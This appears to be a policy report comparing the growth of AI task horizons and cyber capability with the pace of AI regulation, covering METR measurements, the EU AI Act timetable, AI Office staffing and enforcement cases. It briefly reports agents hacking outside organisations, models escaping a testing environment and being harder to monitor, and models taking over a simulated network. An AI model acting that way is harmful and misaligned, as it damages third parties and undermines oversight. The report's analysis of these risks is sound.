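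A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, though readers often misread it as how long an agent can run unattended. When agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so METR compares its two-hour tasks to two hours' work by a new hire or a freelancer. The tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons for other valuable work to differ by orders of magnitude.

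### Doubling times from 2025 to 2026

If the horizon doubles every $d$ days, then after $t$ days it has grown from $H_0$ to

$$H(t)=H_0\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

In March 2025, METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a January 2026 revision that increased the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision barely changed the estimated doubling time over the whole period, but reduced the estimate for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

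METR was largely re-scoring the same models on different tasks, so the fall doesn't mean that AI sped up between the two estimates. Its estimate dropped by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. Lowering the estimates for older models and raising them for newer ones makes the trend line steeper. METR also had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

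By May 2026 the best models had exceeded the range of even this suite, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came on November 20. The new suite has much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months and that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

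| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time (interval) | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First suite | 2019–2025 | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| First suite | Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| January 2026 suite | Since 2023 | 131 days (107–161) | 7 times |
| January 2026 suite | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 suite | Recent models, as reported | 3.6 months, or about 110 days | 10 times |

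The November figure implies much faster growth than the trend METR first published. But it lies inside the interval METR had already given for models since 2023, and it implies slower growth than the estimate for models since 2024. It is good evidence that rapid growth continued through 2026, but weak evidence that growth accelerated.

### Work that needs judgment

METR's newest tests include work that a program cannot grade. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had seen signs of this earlier, when agents did worse on messier tasks and their results dropped substantially once people judged the work as a whole.

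The likely cause is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to a correct answer. This works well in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer at once. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, because it may take months to learn whether the choice was good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much in work whose answers are harder to check.

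AI models appear to handle much shorter tasks in ordinary work at AI companies than in tests. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR side of the comparison from the models' scores on another index, so the exact ratios are uncertain. If the two horizons grew at the same rate, a factor of 33 would put everyday research about five doublings, or 18 months, behind the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. If so, the gap is widening, and METR's doubling time overstates how fast models are improving at the work people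 give them.

Many of the tasks a deployer wants an agent to do fall between these extremes. For example, it is easy to check whether a refund matches the written policy, but not whether a loyal customer should get an exception.

### The cyber tests

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, builds simulated company networks and records whether a model can take one over from start to finish. This measurement doesn't depend on timing human workers or fitting a curve.

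In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On December 1 the institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that both OpenAI models had compromised its most difficult network without help in every run they completed. The institute had hardened this network and had not planted any way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded against it. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

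The tests were easier than a real attack in some respects. The network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Results from two networks of different difficulty also can't establish a doubling time. Still, the best available result went from a first success on an easy network to consistent success on the hardest one in about eight months, and the last step took one model generation. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the hardest network alone would have given little warning of that step.

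### Faster AI research at Anthropic

The doubling times above measure past growth, and would understate future growth if AI has begun to speed up AI research. In autumn 2026, METR investigated whether this was happening at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which gave METR extensive access to internal data.

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capability was advancing at roughly twice its earlier rate, with an interval from about 1.3 to 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. This index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration and saw no bottleneck that would prevent more.

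Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on the cause. The public chart can also be read as showing a smaller acceleration. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew it as a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, plus a slope 1.63 times as steep as before.

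A doubling of overall progress would imply a much larger effect on the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the arithmetic. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Capability depends on both computing power and better algorithms. If the growth of computing power hasn't changed, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms in turn takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, in the form

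$$\text{rate of discovery}\propto\sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{computing power}}$$

so labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. Easy discoveries run out sooner at the faster pace, which pushes Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times. People are often poor judges of their own productivity, and the calculation would give a different answer if computing power mattered more than labour, so the agreement between the two numbers may be partly luck.

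If the rate of progress doubles permanently, the doubling time halves. A horizon that doubled every 3.6 months would then double every 1.8 months and grow a hundredfold in a year instead of tenfold. If each generation of models speeds up research more than the last, the doubling time keeps shrinking, so the formula with a fixed $d$ no longer applies. Cotra points out that a naive extrapolation of this kind reaches superintelligence within a year.

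The time horizons neither confirm nor rule this out. The November doubling time of 3.6 months already includes models from the period when Anthropic was supposedly moving twice as fast, so halving it may count the same acceleration twice. On the other hand, a trend line fitted over several years would understate a change that began in October 2025, and Anthropic's index includes unreleased models. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's January 2026 data. All four fit about equally well but give very different forecasts.

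### Disputes over what the horizon measures

The length of the time horizon is much less certain than its growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid METR's analysis to allow for errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between workers would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

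The formula predicts this. If every human time is too long by the same factor, $H_0$ is wrong but $d$ is unaffected. Even a large error in the level has little effect on dates. With a doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 shifts them by about four months. An error that grows with task length is more serious, because it changes the slope. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger workers, though ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this. If METR did, the longest tasks are longer than it estimates, and growth has been faster than reported.

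Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more as models fail fewer of the test tasks. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older ones.

Nguyen and Fithian question METR's assumption that each doubling of task length makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models with a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line, and the new curve better predicted success on results held out from the fitting. It is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, which means that tasks in that range hardly differ in how hard they are for AI, and a model that can manage the short ones can nearly manage the longer ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours,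 even though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their result is a reason for caution about the steepest growth estimates in the table. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, near the start of the flat stretch, and its successors crossed that stretch quickly. Some of the rapid growth measured from 2023 or 2024 may come from that crossing. The same caution wouldn't apply to the latest models, whose horizons are far above 30 minutes.

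Lewis (2026) raises a deeper objection in *General capability*, arguing that capability has no natural scale. On a temperature scale, a rise from 20 to 30 degrees is the same amount of warming as a rise from 30 to 40, but no measure of AI has equal intervals like these. The Epoch Capabilities Index climbs roughly in a straight line while the time horizon curves steeply upward, and Lewis considers them essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis. If hours of human work were the true scale, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, released within months of each other, would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which seems absurd.

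Lewis is right that nobody can read "capability is growing exponentially" off METR's chart. The objection is weaker against narrower claims. Measures without equal intervals can still show that one model is better than another. A deployer may also care about hours of work for their own sake, since a model that can do week-long jobs is useful in ways that one limited to five-minute jobs isn't. But the objection is a problem for the claim that capability is outpacing governance. Sienicki and Sienicki conceded that capability and control have no common scale. If Lewis is right, capability also lacks an equal-interval scale of its own, so the shape of a curve showing it pulling away from some measure of governance partly reflects the choice of axis.

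Defenders of the trend can point to similar growth on many other tests. A critic of METR writing at Transformer, an AI newsletter, answers that those tests have the same weaknesses as METR's. The critic says their tasks are similarly unrealistic, annotators often guess how long the tasks take humans, and developers train hard for all of them. Lewis raises the related worry that two measures may accelerate together because people design benchmarks to separate the models of the day. The institute's cyber results are somewhat reassuring because that test is built so differently, but they cover only one skill.

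### Peak capability and reliability

A 50% horizon describes something close to the limit of what a model can do. Whether that is good enough depends on whether anyone checks the result. Suppose a person can do a task at cost $h$ or check an agent's attempt at cost $c$, and ignore the small cost of running the agent. If someone checks every attempt and redoes the failures, the expected cost is $c+(1-p)h$. This is cheaper than doing the task by hand whenever

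$$p>\frac{c}{h}$$

A programming job that takes five hours to do and half an hour to check is worth giving to an agent that succeeds more than 10% of the time. Without a check, each failure causes a loss $L$, and the agent is worth using only if

$$p>1-\frac{h}{L}$$

If a clerk costs $5 per refund and an unnoticed mistake costs $500, an agent that replaces the clerk must be right more than 99% of the time to save money. A model can therefore be very useful to a programmer who reviews its work but unfit to run a returns desk alone.

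METR's figures provide little evidence about that level of reliability. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, so it isn't really a separate measurement. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the curve has too few parameters to fit its top and bottom separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can appear to get worse at the 80% level. METR publishes no 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

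GPT-5's 50% horizon was 5.5 times its 80% horizon, so the fitted curve has a $\beta$ of about 0.56. Extending that curve to 99% success gives a horizon of roughly half a minute. This is a crude estimate, because the curve is least trustworthy at its ends. But METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If they do, and the doubling time is 3.6 months, a task would go from 50% to 80% success in about nine months and from 50% to 99% in nearly two and a half years. Organisations that wait for 99% would have that much longer to prepare than they would infer from the headline chart.

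For routine work the delay could be much shorter, because a model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may still be consistent on many of the individual tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A shop that wants an agent for one repetitive job can test it on that job several thousand times to see whether it always succeeds. But the test covers only the cases the shop thought to include, and customers trying to get money from the shop will look for others.

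An AI system can be misused before it is reliable, because someone who can try again needs only one success. The chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$, so at 10% per attempt, 20 attempts succeed at least once 88% of the time. A run cost $168 in the institute's December test, which puts 20 attempts at less than $3,400. Peak capability is therefore a better guide than reliability to what a determined attacker can do. Reliability matters more for what a careful company will deploy without supervision, so governance has less time to deal with misuse than with unsupervised deployment.

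### What the measurements establish about speed

The length of well-defined, checkable tasks that the best models can complete has been growing severalfold each year. This finding holds despite the statistical objections, and the cyber results support it. The latest evidence fits growth of about tenfold a year, though METR's own intervals range from about fivefold to elevenfold for models released since 2023. If tenfold growth continued for the two years that a law might take to write, models could complete tasks about a hundred times as long by the time the law took effect. At the original pace of one doubling every seven months, the tasks would be about eleven times as long.

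There is much less evidence about work that depends on judgment, where progress is slower by an unknown amount. There is also much less evidence that capability growth is accelerating, a claim that rests largely on data Anthropic has kept private.

None of these tests measures how well people can control an agent. METR, for example, records whether an agent finished a task but not whether a supervisor could have noticed a harmful step in time or stopped it.

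## The public record of how long AI rules take to write and enforce

Legislatures and regulators publish the dates on which they act, so governance, like AI capability, has a public record. The delays range from days to years. Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data ten days after a ChatGPT data leak. The European Union's main duties for high-risk AI will first apply more than six and a half years after officials proposed them.

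### How to measure a lag

*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) proposes indicators for robots and their effects on work. These indicators also suit AI in general, and include the time until officials can reliably see a problem, the time from a verified signal to a response, and the share of deployments that reporting covers.

Suppose the shop's refund agent starts breaking the policy on March 1, an employee notices on March 20, and the shop suspends the agent on March 21. The reporting time is 19 days and the response time is one day. If staff check refunds for only one of the shop's five agents, coverage is 20%, and both times describe only that agent. Liu makes the same point about whole sectors, where regulators may respond quickly to the deployments they can see but miss most of the rest.

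Liu measures the time until a substantive response, meaning one that changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, or delivers money or other material help. Press statements and preliminary consultations don't count. The definition is still generous, since a formal review can run for years without changing what any company does.

These indicators apply once a problem exists and an institution can respond to it. If the institution first needs a new law, writing that law may take longer than the rest of the response.

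### The timetable of the EU AI Act

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on AI, and it applies to any company that sells AI there, wherever the company is based. The European Commission's *AI Act* explains that the law sorts uses by risk. The law bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, which include sorting CVs, scoring loan applicants and marking exams. Separate rules cover the providers (roughly, the developers) of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks.

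The dates below come from the Council of the EU's *Timeline* and the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), among other official pages.

| Date | Event | Full months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 21, 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| December 6, 2022 | Member states agree their position | 19 |
| December 9, 2023 | Parliament and member states reach a deal | 31 |
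| August 1, 2024 | The Act enters into force | 39 |
| February 2025 | The first eight bans apply | 45 |
| August 2, 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models apply | 51 |
| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| December 2, 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply | 79 |
| August 2, 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products apply | 87 |

Of the 79 months before the high-risk duties apply, European lawmakers spent 39, about half, writing and negotiating the Act. Another 24 were a transition period, which they chose in advance so that companies and authorities could prepare. The last 16 come from a postponement in 2026.

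The slow drafting also had an advantage. ChatGPT appeared on November 30, 2022, six days before member states agreed on their position. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the concept of general-purpose AI entered the negotiations late and the resulting provisions were vague. But a law that Parliament had finished in 2022 might have had no provisions on these models. To fill in the details, independent experts led the drafting of a code of practice, which took nine months and involved more than a thousand participants.

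The EU took eight months to amend the Act and postpone its high-risk duties, compared with the 39 months it took to write the Act. The Commission proposed the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on November 19, 2025. Parliament passed it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), six days before the high-risk duties would have begun.

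So the 16-month delay was deliberate. The Council of the EU justifies it on grounds of competitiveness and legal certainty in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institutions were also unprepared. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing, describes delays in naming national authorities and in publishing harmonised standards, the technical documents that tell companies how to meet the Act's general requirements. The Commission had requested these standards in May 2023. By mid-2026 it expected them in the last quarter of the year, after the duties were supposed to start. Gardhouse and colleagues call the late standards a key reason for the postponement.

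Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's requirements for high-risk systems excessive and argues that the EU gave itself more time without fixing them. If that is right, more staff and finished standards would only make excessive requirements easier to enforce.

These causes need different remedies. A faster parliament would have shortened the first 39 months but not the wait for standards, which more technical experts might have shortened. Neither remedy would change the mind of a government that wants weaker rules because it fears losing business to the United States or China.

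### What sixteen months means at the current pace

The most recent estimate has the length of task that AI models can complete doubling every 3.6 months. Over the 16-month postponement, that gives

$$\frac{16}{3.6}\approx 4.4 \text{ doublings},\qquad 2^{16/3.6}\approx 22$$

If the trend holds, the best models in December 2027 will complete tasks about 22 times as long as the best models could in August 2026. The factor would be 13 with METR's January 2026 doubling time of 131 days, and less than six with its original estimate of 196 days.

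Risk depends on how often a system causes harm, how bad the harm is and how many people it reaches. None of these has to grow in proportion to task length, so the delay does not necessarily make AI 22 times as dangerous. The postponed duties cover tools such as CV sorters and credit scores, many of which use simple statistics rather than the latest models. A better model might also sort CVs more accurately and reduce the risk.

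The postponement also removes less protection than it might appear to. The Act's bans, its rules for general-purpose models, and older laws on data protection and discrimination still apply. If the high-risk duties had begun on time, companies would have had to comply without finished standards, and some countries would have had no authority to check compliance.

But some risks could grow faster than task length, as the sudden jump in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber results suggests.

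The calculation is more useful for estimating how quickly rules go out of date. If experts finish the standards in late 2026, the duties that rely on them will start to apply about a year later. By then, the best models may complete tasks ten times as long as the best models could when the experts finished.

### The AI Office's staff

The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models and supervises AI systems, including agents, built by the provider of the underlying model. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people, and the figure became a popular example of weak enforcement. Two days later, a Commission official gave slightly different numbers in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026): 38 people in the AI safety team and 34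 in the regulation and compliance team. *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (Politis, 2026) gives a combined total of 71 for the two teams. The AI Office employs 145 people, but some of its six teams do other work, such as promoting research on AI and robotics.

About 70 people is fewer than most outside experts recommend. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice wanted 100 people in the safety unit and 200 working on the Act overall. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the campaign group Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for 2027, if the budget allows.

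But this part of the Act covers few companies. Only 24 model providers had signed the code when Gardhouse and colleagues wrote, or about three officials per signatory. Chloé Touzet of the non-profit SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. Seventy people with the right skills could probably watch five companies closely.

Skills may be the more serious shortage. METR alone has about 30 staff and concentrates on risks from agents, only part of what the AI Office has to cover. Gardhouse and colleagues compared base pay for senior technical jobs:

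| Employer | Base pay, in thousands of US dollars |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office | 52–109 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 126–175 |
| METR | 200–340 |
| Leading AI companies, European offices | 241–422 |

No government can match what the companies pay, but the British institute pays considerably more than Brussels does. It also has priority access to national supercomputers for its tests, whereas Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the AI Office would get computing power.

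Officials who can't run their own tests have to rely on what companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which Pour Demain and others complain that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify such claims, for instance about computing power and test results.

### The first four months of enforcement

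The AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its new powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies, adds that providers of the most advanced models got extra questions.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on September 11 a Commission spokesman warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". By mid-October the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. The first of these incidents, a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face, had become public in late July. By Liu's definition, the investigation counts as a response but the September warning doesn't, so the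 response time was at most about twelve weeks.

In November the Commission sent the two companies further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk also reports that it asked about claims that new models are harder to monitor. The Commission presumably asked for the number of incidents because it didn't know it, more than three months after the first one became public. The open letter urged it to move on to its own evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Fines for breaking the rules on general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover.

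The regulator has so far been quick to ask questions, but nobody can yet say how long a decision will take. In October, Uuk (2026) had already noted criticism of the pace and resourcing of enforcement in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Four months is a short time for a complex case, though, and a regulator that loses its first court case for lack of evidence would probably deter nobody.

### National authorities

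National authorities, not the AI Office, supervise most AI systems. If a small software company builds a refund agent on another company's model, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the agent.

Many member states missed the August 2025 deadline to name these authorities, according to Hanane Taidi in Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). Taidi heads a trade body for companies that test products for compliance. These companies have a stake in the matter because they can't do the work until a national authority approves them, but her claim matches official accounts. In July 2026 the European Commission still wrote that effective enforcement would depend on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources. Gardhouse and colleagues found several member states still working out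 how large their authorities would be. A German draft law proposed the equivalent of 100 full-time staff.

Coverage will therefore probably be lowest among deployers, where most of the agents are. A hundred officials can't inspect every German business that uses AI, so they will have to rely on complaints, registration and occasional inspections.

### Rules tied to training compute

The AI Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Training compute was a reasonable measure because developers can estimate it before training ends, and because models trained with more of it had reliably been more capable.

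A model below the threshold can match one above it by using more computing power when it answers. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe other ways, and they call all improvements that don't come from training the base model "non-model gains". Someone can build better software around a model, with tools and several copies of the model working together, or combine it with data or equipment that the developer never had, such as a government's secret research.

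Each of these can make a large difference. One technique for combining a model's answers let a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen perform about as well as o3-mini, a larger OpenAI reasoning model. Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Specialised data has sometimes improved results as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute. At that rate, a model trained with $10^{22}$ operations could match a model at the EU threshold on one particular task.

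Tests before release have the same weakness, since a developer can't try every tool and program that customers will later connect to the model. When a customer finds a better combination, capability rises but the training compute listed on the official form stays the same.

The threshold still applies to the companies that matter most, because the leading models are far above it, and the Commission can place a model below it in the strict category. Goemans and colleagues agree that rules for models remain necessary and propose additional duties for the companies that build on models and the cloud services that run them. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if lawmakers moved some of the burden to others, but their technical examples are sound regardless of who bears the burden.

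A duty to keep records of automated payments would avoid part of the problem, because it applies however much compute went into the model.

### Rules written for discrete models, applied to agents

The AI Act borrows its approach from product safety law. A company builds a system for a stated purpose, works out how risky that purpose is, meets the matching requirements and puts the system on the market. This suits a product that changes little after it is sold, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that it suits agents poorly, because an agent's risk depends on its tools, permissions and surroundings, all of which can change from week to week.

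The refund agent, for example, is probably not a high-risk system. Customers would have to be told that they are dealing with AI, but the Act would impose few other duties. If the shop then connects the agent to the personnel system and uses it to shortlist applicants for Christmas jobs, the same software becomes high-risk, the strictest category the Act permits, because recruitment is a high-risk use. The shop may also take on the legal duties of a provider. No official has to approve the new use, and the shop may not realise that it has changed the system's legal category.

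In a 2023 study that Gardhouse and colleagues cite, specialists could not clearly place nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI in the categories. The study predates the final text of the Act and the widespread use of agents, so the share could be different now.

The Act's human oversight requirement also fits agents poorly. Providers must design high-risk systems so that a person can halt them "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. Stopping a refund agent prevents further payments but doesn't recover the ones already made. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act doesn't clearly oblige deployers to put in place the oversight measures that providers design. A court might read it more strictly, since deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, but a company that wants to save money on supervision could argue that it has no such duty.

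When an agent causes serious harm, its provider has to report it only if the provider can establish that the system caused it. That can be as hard for the provider as for a victim in court, since each company involved may hold only part of the evidence. Reporting could therefore take a very long time even if everyone obeyed the law.

The October investigation also exposed uncertainty about the Act's scope. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute its reach. This is presumably because the Act applies to companies that place models on the European market, while these agents caused damage during a developer's own tests. The drafters anticipated loss of control, which the code of practice lists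 as a systemic risk, but they may not have anticipated that it would happen before a model was on the market.

### New York City's hiring law

A law can fail even without long delays or awkward definitions. New York City's Local Law 144 is short, specific and already in force. An employer that uses software to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it in July 2023.

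In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, an audit of how New York City enforces its law on hiring software. The city department responsible relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about such software. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. They also made test calls about hiring software to the city's helpline, and three quarters of those calls never reached the department.

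If all 17 cases were real violations, the department had found about 6% of the violations at companies it had chosen to examine. A new statute or higher fine would not have fixed this failure to detect violations. Candidates rarely know that software rejected them, so few complain, and a helpline that misdirects most callers loses some of those complaints.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits on 18 and notices to candidates on 13. Some of the other employers may have complied, because the law applies only to software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs does. The true compliance rate is therefore almost impossible to work out from outside.

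The New York case supports the outpacing claim in one respect, since control was weak even though the technology was familiar and the law was in place. But it is evidence against a simple version of the enforcement claim, because there is no sign that the city's poor policing of hiring software discouraged employers from using it.

### Fast government action

Governments sometimes act much faster than the AI Act's timetable suggests, especially when they already have the power they need.

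| Action | The clock starts | The clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's order against ChatGPT | Data leak, March 20, 2023 | Order, March 30, 2023 | 10 days |
| AI Office's first formal requests | Powers begin, August 2, 2026 | Requests sent, August 24, 2026 | 22 days |
| China's rules on generative AI | Draft, April 11, 2023 | In force, August 15, 2023 | 4 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, November 19, 2025 | In force, July 27, 2026 | 8 months |
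| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 21, 2021 | In force, August 1, 2024 | 39 months |

These examples show that governments can sometimes act quickly enough on AI. But speed is valuable only if officials know enough to choose the right action, companies can predict what the authorities will require, and the action has a sound legal basis.

Italy does fairly well on these questions. Its data-protection authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting people's data to train its models, told users too little, produced false statements about people and did not check ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users, and the authority then published a list of conditions. The service returned on April 28, after OpenAI had added privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to having their data used in training. The authority relied on an existing emergency power under general data-protection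 law, which supports Dickinson's view that old, general rules can handle a new technology. But few companies could have predicted the order, because no other European authority had issued one like it. The full decision also took far longer than the emergency order, with the authority fining OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, almost 21 months later. OpenAI said it would appeal.

The American government acted even more forcefully in 2026. Congress had considered several bills on advanced AI but passed none, so on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) suggests that the action was hard to predict. An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary scheme and disclaimed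 any licensing requirement, but the article finds that the result works like a licensing system. In November, according to The Information, the administration was refusing to release information about the scheme, so outsiders can't tell what officials knew when they acted or what a company would have to do to avoid similar treatment. It is also debatable whether a law meant to keep sensitive technology from going abroad is a proper basis for deciding which models a company may offer.

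The action worked as an emergency stop, taking two models out of use for 19 days. But it was unpredictable, so a hospital or bank that had built a service on either model would have had to switch to another without warning.

The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, moved more slowly and relied on its long-standing power over unfair and deceptive practices. It began investigating Anthropic and OpenAI in the summer of 2026 and confirmed in October that it had issued subpoenas, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands help officials detect problems and decide how to respond, but they don't require companies to stop anything. Companies also won't know what the agency considers unfair until it brings a case or closes the investigation.

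China is the clearest example of fast rule-making. Its internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and had final rules in force by August. The draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer could guarantee. The final version called for providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempted systems not offered to the public. Both versions also required content to reflect "core socialist values", a phrase so broad that companies could not be sure what it required.

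Chinese regulators can move quickly partly because they can issue such rules under existing laws without a vote in the legislature. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of these technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Imposing requirements before the rule is final cuts the lag almost to nothing, but it gives the people affected little chance to point out mistakes before they have to comply.

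The Italian and American actions each targeted one or two large developers, which officials could identify, write to and hold responsible. Italy could suspend ChatGPT nationwide by dealing with a single company. Regulators have no equivalent way to deal with ten thousand shops that have each set up a refund agent differently. Governments may therefore be able to respond quickly to a dangerous model but be slow to notice, let alone correct, the careless use of an ordinary one.

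## Comparisons with robotaxis, medical devices and automated trading

Several industries let machines make consequential decisions before companies began to use AI agents, and their regulators had very different powers. Comparing these industries gives a rough test of the claim that a lack of enforcement capacity holds automation back. If the claim is right, firms should automate more where someone can catch and stop errors, and automation should speed up after new controls arrive. If firms automated heavily before the controls existed, something other than enforcement capacity determined how fast they automated.

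Permits also slow deployment, but they do so because officials enforce a rule, not because they can't enforce one.

### Robotaxis

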